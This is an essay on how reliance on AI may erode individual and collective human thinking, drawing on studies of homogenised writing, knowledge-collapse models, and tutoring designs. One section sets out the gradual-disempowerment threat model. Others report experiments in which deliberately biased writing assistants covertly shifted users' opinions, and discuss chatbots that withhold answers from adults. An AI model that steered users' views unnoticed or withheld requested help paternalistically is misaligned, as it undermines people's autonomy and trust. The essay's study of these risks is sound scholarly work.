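Someone could object that if human minds are already computers, people lose nothing by thinking like machines. Vallor heard a version of this objection in September 2023, when she asked Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, why he called AI "superhuman" although it lacked self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. He replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He added that he saw no reason silicon could not perform any computation a brain can.

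Vallor doubts that computation fully explains the brain, but she accepts that it might. She objects to the idea that human intelligence consists only of completing tasks efficiently. A parent playing with a child is acting intelligently without looking for the quickest way to finish the game.

This reply works even if Bengio is right about the brain. If all thinking is computation, a doctor who considers a patient's history and fears performs a different computation from one who reads out a risk score. The patient can still prefer the first doctor, because calling both of them machines does not make them equally good doctors.

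The objection succeeds against part of what Weizenbaum and Dreyfus wrote. If minds are computers, being a machine is not in itself degrading, and an artificial system might one day do everything that people value in their own thinking. Vallor disputes the second point. She told Nautilus that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen", meaning that a system that feels nothing does not think. She may be right, but the erosion argument depends on whether people keep the abilities they have reason to value, whatever abilities machines turn out to have.

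### Machines that learned from people

Another objection is that the critics feared a kind of machine that few people now use. Dreyfus was attacking programs that followed explicit rules. He argued in 1972 that a machine would need a body to use ordinary language, and thought significant further progress in AI extremely unlikely. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, he allowed that people might in principle talk to computers, but doubted that the techniques of the time would allow it. Schuering and Schmid revisit his arguments in *What Can Computers Do Now?* and note that progress in AI has exceeded even optimistic forecasts.

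Today's language models learned from a lot of human writing, including novels, letters and sermons. Few people would call their usual style cold. A manager who asked a chatbot how to treat a sick employee would probably read about kindness and loyalty as well as costs. If he began to think like the chatbot, he might become more considerate.

Vallor answers that AI is a mirror. She told Nautilus that a chatbot's output reflects what people have put into it but, like a face in a bathroom mirror, has no warmth or depth and nobody behind it. In her view, these systems repeat old patterns with slight variations, whereas people can rearrange what they have learned and make new moral claims.

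The mirror comparison is more convincing about experience than about originality, since a mirror could not have found the 3SUM algorithm that had escaped specialists for decades. It is still a useful warning about moral language. When a friend tells the manager that dismissing the employee would be cruel, she may be drawing on her own illness, and she will have to face him next week if he ignores her. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without having been ill or having anything at stake. Someone who learned to talk about right and wrong mainly from chatbots might become fluent in the language of concern before caring about anyone in particular. Vallor has not shown that this happens, and people also learn moral language from fictional characters in novels.

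So the objection is right that thinking like today's AI need not mean thinking coldly. But many people still believe that machines are coldly logical. Participants in experiments by Goergen and colleagues expected AI to favour analysis over intuition and changed their answers to suit, although the researchers note that this belief may be inaccurate. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that most of the harm computers could do would depend more on the properties people attribute to them than on what they can do. An applicant who hides her sympathy for others because she expects a machine to reward only logic could be harmed this way, especially if the employer has told the model to look for sympathy.

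## When many people rely on the same systems

A group can lose something even when an AI system helps each of its members, because groups benefit from people making different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes/no question, such as whether a bridge is safe. Each person is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number rarely drops below 51. The majority is therefore right about 98 per cent of the time. (This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.)

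Now suppose everyone copies one AI adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each person is right much more often than before, but all 101 people now vote the same way. The majority is wrong whenever the adviser is, so the group makes about five times as many mistakes as before.

| What people do | Average person right | Group right |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 answer independently | 60% | 98% |
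| 21 copy the adviser and 80 answer independently | 66% | 93% |
| All 101 copy the adviser | 90% | 90% |
| All 101 answer independently, and the adviser gets five extra votes | 60% | 99% |

Much of the loss comes long before everyone copies the adviser. If 21 people copy it and it is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 people are right, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. The group does best if people make up their own minds and then count the adviser's answer as about five ordinary votes, because log(0.9/0.1) ÷ log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 5.4.

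The example assumes that the group pools its answers, as a jury, an electorate or a scientific field does. If 101 people each have to decide whether a different mushroom is safe to eat, they should copy the adviser, since about 10 of them will then make a mistake instead of 40. The example also assumes that people are right more often than not. If each person were right only 45 per cent of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is tempting, the majority would be right about 16 per cent of the time, and copying the adviser would be much more accurate.

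People were never fully independent in their judgements. Long before AI, they read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks, so a real group has less independence to lose than a group whose members are fully independent. How much AI harms a group depends on whether it makes people's judgements more alike than they already were.

### Words, opinions and ideas

The best evidence of convergence comes from writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to polish texts written by people. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike in complexity, with the variance falling by 21 to 50 per cent. Programs that infer an author's traits from writing were also about six percentage points less accurate on the polished texts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

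Sourati and colleagues found that computer science papers, Reddit stories and local news articles also became less varied after ChatGPT's release. This evidence is weaker because the computer science papers were already becoming more alike, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict the changes.

People can paste a chatbot's sentences into their writing without adopting its vocabulary, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Their 2026 revision covers 737,083 hours of podcasts. They compared words ChatGPT favoured with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above the level this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT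 favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no such rise.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers say people influence one another's vocabulary about as much. But unlike friends and colleagues, who influence a person's speech in many different ways, one popular chatbot can lead millions of people towards the same words.

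This kind of convergence can reverse. By the last months of the data, "delve" had fallen to 15 per cent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. Newer models used the word less, and people had come to associate it with AI. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common.

Shared opinions matter more for a group's decisions than shared vocabulary, because people who all use words like "delve" can still disagree. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people, which extend Maurice Jakesch's earlier work on writing with a one-sided model. The assistant suggested biased ways to finish people's sentences about issues such as the death penalty, and the attitudes people expressed afterwards moved towards its bias. Warning people about the bias beforehand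 or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that if enough people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers deliberately built the bias into the assistant. A population-wide shift would also depend on most people using systems biased in the same direction. If conservatives and liberals chose assistants with opposite biases, the same effect would push their views further apart.

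A bias can also grow as it passes between people and machines. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. People then saw the answer of a program that had learned and exaggerated a slight human tendency to answer "sad". They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the program disagreed with them, but on only 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. Because the program leaned towards "sad", most of its disagreements pushed people towards that answer. Across experiments with 1,401 people, bias grew more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with other people. If a company trained its next program on the new answers, that program could start with a larger bias.

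There is also evidence that people's ideas converge. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more like one another. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews similar findings. For instance, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas and more detailed ones, but different users' ideas overlapped more. Indians who used a language model to write about their own culture wrote more like Americans and mentioned fewer local rituals and symbols.

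The review by Sourati and colleagues is less convincing on reasoning. They fear that people will adopt the step-by-step style in which language models set out solutions and neglect other ways of thinking. As an example of what could be lost, they cite children from the Menominee, a Native American people, who often grouped animals by how they depend on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. They offer no direct evidence that people's reasoning is narrowing in this way, and they acknowledge that nobody has followed users over a long period. Using the same system can even broaden the range of what people try, as it did for the professional Go players who departed from earlier human games after AlphaGo.

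### Learning less and leaving less to learn

Copying can also reduce what there is to copy. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, set out a mathematical model in which AI advice improves each decision but gradually destroys the knowledge that good decisions need. It works like this:

1. To decide well, a person needs general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of her own case. A doctor has to know how a disease works as well as what her patient's symptoms are, and the symptoms tell her nothing useful if she does not understand the disease.
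2. She learns about her own case through effort, and the same effort adds slightly to general knowledge. A programmer who fixes a fault may post the solution online. She gains almost nothing from the post herself, so she ignores that benefit when she decides how hard to work.
3. An AI agent tells her about her own case. She decides better with less effort, but she also adds less to general knowledge.
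4. The world changes, so old general knowledge becomes less useful unless people keep adding to it.
5. When general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from studying their own cases, so the next generation makes even less effort.

The fourth step has a simple formula:

1/X<sub>next</sub> = 1/(X + C) + D

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision, C is what people's effort adds to it, and D is the uncertainty added by changes in the world. Suppose X and C are both 1 and D is 0.5. Then X stays at 1, because people replace exactly what becomes outdated. If AI leads people to halve their contribution, X falls to about 0.86 in the next generation and eventually settles at 0.78. The 0.78 figure assumes that their contribution stays at half its old level, but in the model people's effort falls again because general knowledge has shrunk.

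Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls, which economists measure as an elasticity. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below that value, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower the more accurate the AI is. Above it, a society that starts with too little general knowledge slides towards having none, and if the AI is accurate enough, every society does. Once general knowledge is gone, even excellent advice about individual cases is worthless, because people need general knowledge to use it.

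Making AI more accurate therefore helps up to a point, beyond which it does harm in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could do best by suppressing AI advice until knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting the AI's accuracy. They also show that helping people share what they learn always improves matters. Sharing seems the better policy, because limiting accuracy would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones.

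*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model, including that nobody has measured the crucial elasticity. A value of 4 looks high compared with the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay, which economists usually estimate at well below 1. But a student who can get a free answer in seconds may cut her effort sharply. The paper does accept some evidence that contributions are declining, citing a 25 per cent fall in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. That supports the third step, though the loss of knowledge may be smaller than the fall in posts, since some of the missing posts would have repeated old answers.

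Its objection that AI can itself produce general knowledge is stronger, and mathematics in 2026 supports it. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this and added a steady supply of machine discoveries to the model. In that version, general knowledge never disappears, but more accurate advice still reduces it. This result assumes that the supply of discoveries stays fixed as the advice improves. In practice, systems that give better advice may also discover more, which could more than replace what people no longer contribute. A total collapse therefore seems unlikely in subjects where a computer can check the answers. The model is more worrying for nursing or teaching, where much of what people know comes from handling cases themselves.

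In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), Yang, Casper and 28 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Kellin Pelrine, group these feedback loops with two other dangers, persuasion and cognitive offloading. They argue that the three are likely to amplify one another. For example, a voter who has stopped weighing arguments for himself may be easier to persuade, and if he then posts his new views, later systems may learn from them. They conclude that people may need to act before they lose the collective ability to do so. They also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default. Forethought, a research organisation, similarly argues that feedback loops could make people's understanding of the world much better or much worse.

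### Institutions that no longer need people

Even well-informed people might lose their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
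3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people will lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For instance, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to shape the law.
6. If people lose influence almost everywhere, they may be unable to get it back or even to meet their basic needs.

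Taxes show how the third premise might work. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do so. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less bargaining power. A general strike, for example, would achieve little if machines did the work.

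Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Burck hoped that firms would lose out to competitors if they left their judgement to machines, but this becomes less likely as machines improve. People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. A student who expects software to do most legal work in ten years has less reason to spend six years training as a lawyer. If enough students chose other careers, the shortage of lawyers would encourage firms to automate sooner.

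The claim that institutions will stop serving people they do not need is the hardest to assess. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners and on people too ill to work, partly out of moral concern. But pensioners vote, and most people who cannot work have relatives who can, so these cases don't show what would happen if institutions needed nobody. The closest precedents are states that rely on oil revenue. Many have given their citizens little say in government, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests strong institutions can survive without depending on people's wages.

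People could lose influence this way even if they reasoned as well as ever. But weaker reasoning would make the problem worse, because citizens who could no longer follow a budget or a court ruling would find it harder to notice that an institution had stopped serving them.

### If the shared system fails

In *The Singularity*, an essay written before today's chatbots, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that people were handing control to machines through a series of sensible steps. Only a fool would now do long sums on paper, he wrote, and a doctor who defied a provably better diagnostic program would risk a lawsuit. He saw nothing wrong with leaving such drudgery to machines as long as people did not overestimate them and somehow kept their own skills. Otherwise, people could end up "becoming helpless if they ever shut down".

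Dennett thought the greater danger was giving clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. That description fits current AI less well than it fit the systems he knew. But his warning about helplessness matters more as machines improve, because people have more reason to depend on them.

A shared system makes such a failure worse. Suppose 100 clinics each run their own diagnostic program, and each program fails one day in a hundred. On a typical day one clinic is in trouble, and it can send its patients to the others. If all the clinics rely on a single online service that fails just as often, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on the same day and no clinic can help another. That day would be much less dangerous if doctors could still work unaided. Dennett went further and claimed that people could destroy society within days if the internet crashed,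 but he gave no evidence for this. A long outage would probably affect hospitals and banks far more than farms.

### Specialists, rival systems and slow change

A society does not need everyone to think independently about everything. Eleven specialists who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent, will reach the right verdict by majority vote about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 101 ordinary voters. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, by Robbins, makes a related objection to the model of knowledge collapse, which treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlap between generations. But some people love learning for its own sake, and older people teach younger ones. In the model's terms, a few such people might add enough to general knowledge to keep it from collapsing.

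This is a good reason to doubt that knowledge will vanish just because most people stop contributing. But the specialists protect a group only while they remain independent. If all 11 consult the same system before they vote, the group is again relying on one opinion. Someone also has to train their successors, and other people must be able to tell who the specialists are.

Competition between AI companies could help in a similar way. If the 101 voters divided themselves evenly among five advisers that were each right 90 per cent of the time, and the advisers' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99 per cent of the time, so both the individual voters and the group would be more accurate than before. But developers train rival models on much of the same text and by similar methods. If half of each adviser's errors were shared by all five, the majority would be right only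 about 95 per cent of the time, less often than the majority of the original voters.

Specialised systems may preserve more variety than competing general ones. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model systems that gather people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In the model, local systems that learn from nearby people or about one topic reliably improve people's learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsens it in at least one respect. This result is also theoretical, but it suggests that counting AI companies is less informative than checking whether their systems learn from different sources.

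Institutions may also change too slowly for the gloomier predictions to come true. Courts, schools and ministries often keep old procedures for decades, and laws can require human judges or doctors even when machines would be cheaper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as support for gradual disempowerment, but acknowledge that there is little evidence of how it would unfold. The experiments involved ten minutes of work on fractions, so they cannot show how institutions such as parliaments will change.

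Slow change gives people time to notice a loss, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Suppose a tax office replaces 5 per cent of its remaining inspectors with software each year. No single cut looks alarming, but after 20 years only about 36 per cent of the inspectors are left. If the office tested each year how well its staff could audit a company without the software, it could stop the cuts while it still had enough inspectors to train new ones.

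## Getting help without losing the ability

A yearly test would show the tax office that its inspectors were losing their skill, but not how they could keep it while using the software. Designers and teachers have four main methods for preserving skill. They can make people answer before seeing the machine's answer, offer hints and questions instead of solutions, show the machine's uncertainty or the arguments against its answer, or schedule practice without the machine. Each method has drawbacks, usually extra time and sometimes lower accuracy.

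### Thinking before seeing the answer

Hospitals use checklists and pauses to interrupt doctors' quick judgements and make them reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. In some conditions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

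The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, though they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered their success on the meals the AI got right from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, presumably because people who think for themselves sometimes reject good advice. This loss affects more decisions as AI improves, because the AI is right more often. If both effects stayed the same size with an AI that was wrong only one time in twenty, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

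That might be an acceptable tradeoff for preserving an ability, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at doing the task on their own. They also found no significant difference among the three kinds of forcing, so answering first may work no better than a short wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

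AI systems now often show a plan before they start work, which gives people another chance to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review such plans for writing tasks. Some had to look for the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But people found the what-if questions more helpful, so their preferences are a poor guide to which questions work.

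Pay and immediate feedback also made people reject more wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but people can rarely check their answers to everyday questions right away.

Showing the AI's uncertainty is less intrusive. In one condition tested by Buçinca and colleagues, people saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only its explanation. Someone who sees a low confidence figure has a reason to check the answer but no specific point to examine. An opposing argument gives her something to think about, but there is less direct evidence on whether it helps.

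### Questions in place of answers

The guarded tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial prevented the harm that a plain chatbot caused. A longer experiment, described by Poulidis in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, tested whether learners should also be able to ask for solutions. More than 200 chess club members trained for 12 weeks with an app that gave everyone automatic tips and let some request the solution. Those who could request solutions improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those who got only the tips, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Both groups had AI, so the experiment does not show how either compares with practice without AI.

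Gousopoulos (2026) separated the effect of an AI system from that of the lesson around it in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* Secondary pupils in three groups of 90 studied how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI assistant that asked questions, asked for evidence and raised counter-arguments, but would not make the decision for them. Another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons. Pupils completed worksheets on their own before and after the lessons, and researchers scored them from 7 to 28.

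| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 |
| Inquiry without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 |

The AI group gained 3.4 points more than the pupils in ordinary lessons, but inquiry without AI accounts for about 2 of those points. The other 1.4 may not all be due to the assistant, because its users were also briefed on how to check claims against sources, which could have helped by itself. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, and 90 pupils make up only a few classes, so differences between teachers could also have affected the results. The final test came soon after the lessons. Because no group used a plain chatbot, the study cannot show that an assistant that asks questions works better than one that gives answers.

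Plain chatbots do not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them, and they had chosen to use it that way. All the students knew they would have to show what they had learned, which may be why so few did this.

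### Practice without the machine

Scheduled practice is the most direct way to keep a skill, but researchers have tested it less than the other methods. Bainbridge recommended it for plant operators. Working unaided may not be enough, since the Polish doctors did some colonoscopies without AI and their detection rate in those still fell. If AI caused the drop, one reason could be a lack of feedback, because a doctor who misses a growth usually does not find out. She would find out if she practiced on recorded cases with known answers.

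### Study modes, and who uses them

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a version of their chatbot that guides students with questions. OpenAI calls its version study mode. Two of the companies have since reported randomised trials.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with more than 300 college students. Those with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in a microeconomics exam than those who studied with ordinary online resources. In neuroscience, the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI did not compare study mode with plain ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether study mode's questions helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well.

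Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Google's Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that. Teachers planned these lessons, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the result is evidence for Guided Learning combined with this teaching. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, so this kind of help could widen the gap between strong and weak pupils.

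In both trials, researchers or teachers gave students the study mode, so neither shows how many would choose it over easily available plain answers. Evidence from other tutors is discouraging. Chalkbeat reports a study in which middle school pupils rarely used Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, when it was optional. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called the tutor "a non-event" for many students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had guidance on using a chatbot with students who could use it as they liked. All of the guided students asked for help with the process instead of just answers, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

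Students often say they want AI that supports their thinking. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays by pupils at three Swiss schools and found that 26 asked for this kind of AI, for example one that withholds solutions. But pupils may write this in a school essay and still want the answer late at night. They can also get round a tutor that withholds it. *TeachLM* (2025) tested the three companies' modes and found that ChatGPT's still gave answers away with little prompting. Even if a mode were strict, a pupil could open another chatbot.

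### Koralus's questioning machine

The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI to help people by questioning them in every part of life. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts from a dilemma. People who refuse AI may become less and less able to achieve their goals as life grows more complicated. People who let it frame all their choices may end up with "autocomplete for life". The argument for a way out has three steps:

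1. A question can change someone's mind by his own standards, no matter who asks it. Suppose a man defines knowledge as justified true belief. Someone asks whether he would know that it was noon if he had read the time from a broken watch that happened to be right. He will probably say no and give up his definition, and his new view is still his own.
2. A judgement is in good order if it would survive the other questions that are relevant to it. Koralus calls this erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning.
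3. A system that helps people reach such judgements can therefore change their views without taking away their autonomy.

The example for AI to follow is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions but accepts that she may answer them differently. The tutor also knows when to stop raising questions, because someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether there is better company elsewhere.

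Koralus recognises that questions can also be used to manipulate people. A hurried customer who would, on reflection, choose fish may order something else if a delivery app asks whether he has seen today's most popular dish. So the system must itself aim at the truth, and Koralus wants users to own their systems, keep their conversations private and choose between competing products. In a lecture published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, he asked whether such a system would need some autonomy of its own.

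The argument is a good account of why someone can accept outside help and still think for herself, but it is less clear how she would recognise an honest questioner. A savings adviser that earns commissions could ask excellent questions about every fund except its own, and competition protects customers only if they can tell such an adviser from an honest one.

A person who always waits for the machine's questions may also fail to learn to ask her own, which is part of directing an inquiry. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) offers tentative evidence of this. AI-recommended hints lowered self-regulated learning (how well students plan and monitor their own study) among the strongest third of 121 students, though the effect on the whole group could have been due to chance. Good teachers reduce their help as a student improves, and a machine that asks questions would need to do the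 same.

### The objection from paternalism

An adult who asks an AI for an answer and gets a question may reasonably object. Cognitive autonomy includes deciding when to rely on somebody else, and a designer who withholds the answer to protect her autonomy takes that decision away from her. He also knows little about her situation. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that a student who seems to be avoiding work may have been stuck for hours.

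Plain answers are not neutral either, but that does not justify adding friction. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that giving one authoritative answer is a design choice that hides other points of view. Koralus makes a similar point about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. People always choose in some setting, but it does not follow that someone may design the setting to steer them. A plain answer also has an advantage over every other default because the user asked for it.

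People can want two incompatible things. Many of the chess players knew that frequent help might hold them back but asked for it anyway when a position was hard, according to PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help*. A player who wants to improve could switch off solutions before an hour's training. If the app refused her a solution 20 minutes later, it would be following her own decision, which she could change the next day.

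So the objection succeeds against friction that a company imposes on adults without asking, but not against friction they choose for themselves or accept by joining a course. If friction is optional, though, most people will probably never turn it on, and some of them will lose abilities they would have liked to keep. A chatbot could reduce this loss by occasionally asking users whether they want to learn how to do a task or just get it done. The question would interrupt them for a few seconds and leave the decision to them.

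### Who may decide which abilities to keep

Other people have a claim to overrule the user if they would suffer from the loss of her ability, or if she cannot yet judge what it is worth. Companies have the weakest claim, because they rarely know why someone is asking and may profit from her dependence, yet they set the defaults. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI said it planned to train study mode's behaviour directly into its main models. That would be fine if it only made ChatGPT better at teaching people who want to learn. But if it made ChatGPT hold back answers from everyone, one company would be deciding for more than a billion people which abilities they should practise.

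A pupil cannot make this decision well, because she does not know what she could do with algebra or the ability to write a well-argued essay. Her school may therefore insist that she learn them, as it did before AI, and answer to parents and the public for its choice. It should concentrate on abilities that keep many later choices open, and leave more to her as she gets older. The school cannot control which chatbot she uses at home, but it can test her without one, which gives her a reason to use the chatbot as a tutor.

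A doctor who performs colonoscopies with AI should not decide alone how much to practise without it either, because her patients would suffer if she could not manage without it. Her profession is better placed to set the standard, since it can compare many doctors and learn how often the software fails. But practising without AI can also harm patients. Judging by the Norwegian results, a less experienced doctor who did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI might miss growths in three to eight more patients. She could avoid this by practising on recordings, or by inspecting the bowel alone first and then checking with the AI, though inspecting twice would take longer. Experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so their patients might not be harmed if they practised unaided.

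A tourist in Lisbon who asks an AI system the way to the station should simply get directions. If she never learns to read a map, the loss is mostly hers, and if her phone dies she can ask a passer-by. If the system first asked her which way she thought the station was, she could miss her train. If she is learning Portuguese, she might want the system to make her attempt the menu before translating it, but that is her decision.
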